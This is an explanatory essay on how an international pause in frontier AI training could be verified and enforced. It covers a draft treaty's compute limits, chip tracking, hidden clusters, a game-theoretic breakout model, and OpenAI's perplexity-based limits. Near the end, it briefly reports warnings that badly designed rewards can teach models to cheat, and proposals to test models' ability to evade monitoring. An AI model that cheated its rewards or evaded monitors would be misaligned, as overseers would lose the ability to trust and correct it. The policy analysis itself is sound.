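During a pause, data centres would keep running existing models, and inspectors would have to tell that work from training. One method is for the operator to log everything its chips do. Inspectors then rerun a sample of the logged work and check whether the results match. They would have to rerun the sample in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code, and rivals would find it hard to agree on one.

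A simpler method is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, but answering users' questions in text requires much less. Without seeing any code, inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Reinforcement learning makes this less reliable, because much of its computing goes into having the model attempt tasks, which is the same kind of work as answering users' questions.

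Hardware could also enforce the rules. A second processor in a tamper-resistant case could compare a chip's memory with the work its operator declared, or block the chip from connecting to unapproved ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such devices. A pause that began soon would therefore have to rely mostly on inspectors on site.

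Governments would also use spies, interviews with researchers and rewards for whistleblowers. These methods need no new technology, and a defector gave the West its best early account of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until someone can build it safely. Their report of November 2025 includes a draft treaty. It limits training by the number of arithmetic operations a run performs:

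| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

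Within 120 days, members would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

The United States and China would initially form the treaty's executive council, and each could veto its decisions. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, could follow the rules without signing, as it already does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

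The draft is stricter than a pause at the current frontier. It would ban training new models with more than 10²⁴ operations, a level that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another on that scale, even one that was no better. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because better methods get more capability out of the same amount of computing. The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a track record of solving the problem of keeping AI under control. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign, and propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information.

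### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040 Plan A*, a slower plan that it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

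Under the plan, each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centres. Training would take place only in audited clusters, and research would be open to view. According to Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, the aim is to let both countries take the time to become confident in their systems' safety without fearing that the other is cutting corners. Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that the plan would spread power across more companies and countries.

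The two plans differ most over research. The MIRI draft bans work that would make general AI more capable, while Plan A lets rivals see it. Sharing research makes a surprise less likely, but it also gives both countries the same ideas, so they would probably be closer in capability when the pause began.

Plan A also halts development much later than Scher and colleagues propose. They want to halt before AI can do most AI research, because after that point inspectors would have to monitor how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. This is already partly a problem, since existing models write most of Anthropic's code.

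### Hidden data centres

Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

The danger of a hidden cluster depends on how much computing a useful model takes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news story. With the same assumptions about chip speed that Scher and colleagues use, a hidden cluster would need roughly this long:

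| H100s hidden | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

A cluster near the limit of detection could therefore match the computing used to train a 2026 frontier model in about four months. Its chips would cost a little over $300 million at 2025 prices, which a major state could easily afford. This is probably the best evidence for premise 4. The estimate somewhat overstates what a cheating state could do, because developers also need computing for experiments, and a state that wanted a lead would have to surpass existing models.

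A state could also spread a training run over several smaller sites, since developers are learning to train models across distant data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips instead of searching for suspicious buildings. A state can hide 10,000 chips only if 10,000 are missing from the records. Under the MIRI draft, broken chips count as working until inspectors have overseen their destruction. Tracking would work best if it began before a state had built up a secret stock, and Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet.

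### Classified military clusters

A classified military data centre poses a different problem. A rival may know exactly where it is and still not be allowed in, because the computers that run the armed forces' existing models hold target lists and intelligence.

The MIRI draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated checks there. Inspectors could measure a site's power use, heat and network traffic without seeing its data. But according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it is difficult to tell what chips are doing from power use alone, especially if a state is trying to mislead the inspectors.

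Chips that report only whether a cluster is complying would reveal less, but both armies would have to trust the device. People have long suspected the National Security Agency of putting subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards, and China would expect something similar here. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two security processors, one made by each side, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. A laboratory could also take apart one in every thousand finished devices. This check would have a 63% chance of including at least one tampered device if there were 1,000 of them, and a 95% chance if there were 3,000.

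A defence ministry would also fear that a rival could switch off its chips during a war. The MIRI draft lists remote shutdown as a possible method but leaves the decision to the executive council, which acts only by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each block a shutdown of their own chips. That might reassure both militaries, but it would make remote shutdown useless against the two states most able to break the treaty.

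Governments could instead exempt a small number of military chips from inspection. A thousand H100s would take more than three years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But an army serving frontier models to hundreds of thousands of staff probably needs many more chips than that, and better algorithms would make even a small exemption more dangerous every year.

### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, the 1,000 exempt chips could do in about four months what would originally have taken them more than three years. To keep the same control over capability, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to a single chip within about two and a half years. After that, they would have to monitor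 ordinary people's computers.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold by itself.

The MIRI draft bans the research to avoid this. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, few enough for governments to interview them and watch for unexplained job changes. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows, since such methods would suggest someone had done banned research.

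The limits on algorithm research look like the weakest part of the plan. A new algorithm can fit in a short document, and a secret team could be small because AI now does much of the work that once required a large staff. The team would still need chips to test its ideas, which is a reason to limit unmonitored clusters as well as research. Even so, inspectors could probably only slow the improvement of algorithms.

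### How long a state would have to respond

Inspectors have to catch a breakout while there is still time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, published in November 2026, the economist Li Gan models how long that window is and how it changes during a pause.

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the speed of the follower's own research is constant, a follower catches a halted leader after

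*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

months, where *G* is the gap, *a* is the follower's own monthly progress and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

Suppose the follower is 29.4 units behind the leader, its own research adds 1 unit a month, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month. At first the follower gains 4.9 units a month, 3.9 of them from diffusion. At that rate it would cover 29.4 units in six months. But once the leader halts, catching up takes 12 months, because the follower has less left to copy as the gap shrinks.

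In the full model compute also grows, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. If both countries pause, their models stay as they are while their chips accumulate. A breakout that starts later therefore moves faster:

| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

The leader's response window is this time minus the time it needs to restart its own programme. The window shrinks even though the visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same.

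### When cooperation pays

In Gan's model, a pause holds if monitoring is strong enough to deter cheating and light enough a burden for both states to accept. Gan sets the value of a mutual pause at 2.5 for each state and the value of a race at 1.0. If one state successfully breaks out of the pause, it gets 3.2 and the state that waits gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the breakout in time, the other state resumes development and both are back in a race.

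A state no longer gains by cheating once the chance of catching it in time reaches 32%, because its expected payoff from cheating (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2) is then about 2.5, the same as its payoff from complying. If inspectors find a breakout at an average rate of *m* per month and the window for catching it lasts *w* months, the chance of catching it is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *mw* = 0.383. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring.

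That monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 27 × *m*. Since a mutual pause gives each state a payoff 1.5 higher than a race, neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The shortest window that still allows cooperation, which Gan calls the critical window, is therefore 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and from then on the monitoring lowers each state's payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

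Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 31.8. By then the planned three-year pause would end before a state that cheated could catch up, so the calculation would no longer apply. Doubling the cost would raise the critical window to 13.79 months, longer than the 12 months available on the first day, so the two states would never agree. If the leader needed two months to restart, cooperation would last only until month 10.9.

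A 32% chance of detection may be enough to deter a government that makes decisions as the model assumes, but an attempted breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. A cautious defence ministry might want the chance of success below 10%, which would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either state in the example is willing to pay for, even at the start. Gan's numbers support Premise 4's claim that no state could be "sure", but they also suggest that a pause may not require states to be sure.

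### Which numbers are assumed

The shrinking window follows from the way the model works, but the 18.9-month figure depends on inputs that Gan chose. The values assigned to a pause, a race, a breakout and the cost of monitoring are not based on evidence. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that the follower's window for responding if the leader cheats stays at 12 months. If that window shrank too, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

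The model's monitoring cost covers inspectors and equipment but not the military secrets that inspectors might learn. Coe and Vaynman consider the exposure of such secrets the main obstacle to arms control. Doubling the monitoring cost rules out cooperation in the model, so leaving out this exposure could affect the result more than any other modeling choice.

In the model, a breakout is also decisive once the follower passes the leader's frozen level. But in the main example, a leader that waited the full three years would still be the first to build AI better than human scientists in every field. Gan's result therefore applies if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, as it might be in hacking.

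Countries that are nearly equal have less time. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and gained nothing from diffusion, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the baseline cost. This is a problem for Plan A because its openness would tend to make the two countries more equal before a five-year pause.

The threat to resume development deters cheating only if a state would really carry it out, and a state that expected a race to end in catastrophe might prefer to wait. The fear of AI that makes states want a pause can therefore also make it harder to enforce. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the threat is not credible for the first six months, and cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

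States could, however, lengthen the pause through its terms. If both did the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, a pause would be worth more, and cooperation would last until month 25.5. They could also stop their stocks of chips from growing, since the window shrinks only because compute accumulates. The MIRI draft would let the executive council cap chip production for this reason. If states also dismantled existing chips and factories, a state that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of today's models.

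A state may also leave openly. Finke recommends four months' notice, because that is the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. The other members could use those months to prepare, so an open exit is less dangerous than a secret one. Finke would set a fixed period for the first phase and have a new organisation work out the conditions for relaxing the limits afterwards. However, developers could spend the last months before a fixed end date preparing for rapid development once it passes.

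### A pause in the United States alone

If American companies lead and everyone else copies them, the United States might not need an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows that, if export controls and very strong protection of model weights preserved the American lead, the United States could control frontier development through domestic law, at least in the short term. It would then not need to inspect China.

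Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could pause for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Gan's estimate is longer, at 12 months, because the follower has less to copy once the leader stops. Better security would add a little more time. If the United States halved the rate at which its ideas reached the follower, it could pause for 15.2 months without losing its lead.

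In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, reduces the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A mutual pause of the same length reduces it only slightly further, to 27%. These figures depend on the assumption that the first country to build AI better than human scientists in every field removes the danger from its rival's AI. Without that assumption, the risk after a pause by the leader alone is 94%, compared with 99% in a race.

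An American pause could therefore be worthwhile for up to a year, but the United States would have no lead at the end and could not safely pause for longer. It would not be enough for people who think AI safety needs several years of work, or who worry about an accident in a Chinese laboratory. An agreement between the United States and China would not last indefinitely either if other countries stayed out. Scher and colleagues think the next developer would catch up in a couple of years.

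### The powers enforcement would need

Critics of a worldwide pause object that enforcing it would require oppressive powers. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of their plan, including central control of AI chips and tracking of researchers. But they argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made.

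Monitoring large data centres is not especially oppressive. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Under the MIRI draft, owners could keep their data centres, and people with smaller clusters could move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely.

The research ban is harder to defend. Governments already restrict research on nuclear weapons, but the draft would cover a field in which people publish freely and would give officials a reason to question scientists about their ideas. Without the ban, algorithms would eventually improve so much that monitoring would have to include home computers. A halt of decades would force a choice between the ban and this wider monitoring, but a short pause could avoid it because the monitoring threshold would not have to fall far.

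The draft would also concentrate power in the United States and China, which would set the rules for everyone and could decide which other states joined them on the council. The rule that both must consent would protect only those two countries, each from the other. Members would deny AI chips to countries that stayed out, and could move from sanctions to disrupting a forbidden project by other means. A smaller country might reasonably see this as two rivals agreeing to keep a technology for themselves.

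Scher and colleagues list further drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI, damage to the American lead, losses to industry and financial markets, and possible leaks of secrets through inspections. They accept these because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. A government that thinks extinction much less likely would probably not accept them.

### Limits on capability instead of computing

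In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting what models can do instead of how much computing goes into them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. Developers would not pass the first limit until they had made a specified improvement in monitoring AI behaviour.

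OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A newer model, at about 0.76, began producing major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next fragment of text a typical probability of 37%, and the newer model gave it 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

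On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the idea more broadly, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They want limits on how far AI may exceed people, and those limits could rise as safety improves. They also want developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. They added that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

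A limit based on perplexity would also capture progress from better algorithms, which a limit on computing misses. One METR researcher, speaking personally and quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred perplexity for that reason. But it measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

Kaplan made this the centre of Anthropic's reply on 4 December. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its score. Kaplan compared the scores of several OpenAI models with their results on a general index of capability:

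| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on the first stage would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, including tests of their ability to evade monitoring, with outside auditors based at the company and a delay before the company uses a new model to build the next one.

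Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against relying on perplexity alone. Pachocki had already acknowledged that it misses later gains and is hard to compare between laboratories, and proposed using it alongside other measurements. His proposal is also far from complete. PYMNTS' *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do, and that outsiders cannot check its figures.

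A common limit would work as a pause for the first developer to reach it, while those further behind kept going until they drew level. In Gan's model, a breakout leaves the least time to respond when developers are level. Inspectors would also need access to a model to test it, whether by perplexity or by Kaplan's alternatives. Companies might grant that access, but a government hiding a military model would not, so states would still have to track the chips.
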